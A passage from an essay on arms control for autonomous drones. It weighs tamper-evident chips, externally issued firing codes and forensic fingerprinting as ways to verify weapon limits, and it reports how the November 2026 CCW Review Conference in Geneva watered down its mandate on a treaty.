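Engineers could also slow the change by storing a few permanent prohibitions on a chip that nobody can rewrite, behind a seal that breaks when someone opens the case. Changing them would then mean replacing the chip in every drone. At two hours per drone, ten technicians would need 40 hours for a fleet of 200, and the broken seals would still be there at the next inspection. But correcting a mistake on the chip would take the same 40 hours. Mission rules change too often to store this way, so the army could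 still loosen those with an ordinary update.

A stricter design would require each drone to get a new code every few days from an outside body, which would first check the latest log. A drone without a current code could not fire. This would deal with changes made between visits, but an enemy could stop the fleet from firing by jamming its communications, and few governments would let outsiders disarm them during a war.

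Gubrud and Altmann's approach largely avoids the problem because investigators examine a particular attack and do not need to know what was in the drone on the day of a visit. An investigation comes too late to protect the people in the hospital, but it can still deter officers who expect one, if the body holding the fingerprints has the right to demand the records. A foreign or international body would normally need a treaty to have that right.

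### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

States have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already has five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend its legal status, according to Anews. The experts may recommend a binding protocol, but states have not agreed to adopt one.

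Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that, early in the week, most of the states present supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. But the convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. At about two in the morning on the last night, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

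Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and argued that a binding treaty is still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had voted in a UN committee the month before to call for negotiations. Løvold is harsher and concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to look elsewhere. He has a point about the procedure, since Russia and the United States can each veto any move towards binding rules in this forum. A treaty made elsewhere could proceed without them, but it would not bind them.

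The mandate also leaves open whether the instrument will require technical limits inside weapons. The same expert process listed such limits in its 2023 report, including restrictions on the types of target a system can engage and on the duration, area and scale of its operation. An army could write all of these into software and remove them in the same ways it could remove a hospital rule. If a treaty required the limits but didn't cover their removal, a drone would comply as long as it had them on the day of its legal review. To cover removal, the experts would have to add a duty to record changes, a place to deposit the fingerprints and a right to request the records, and then get every participating state to accept these additions.
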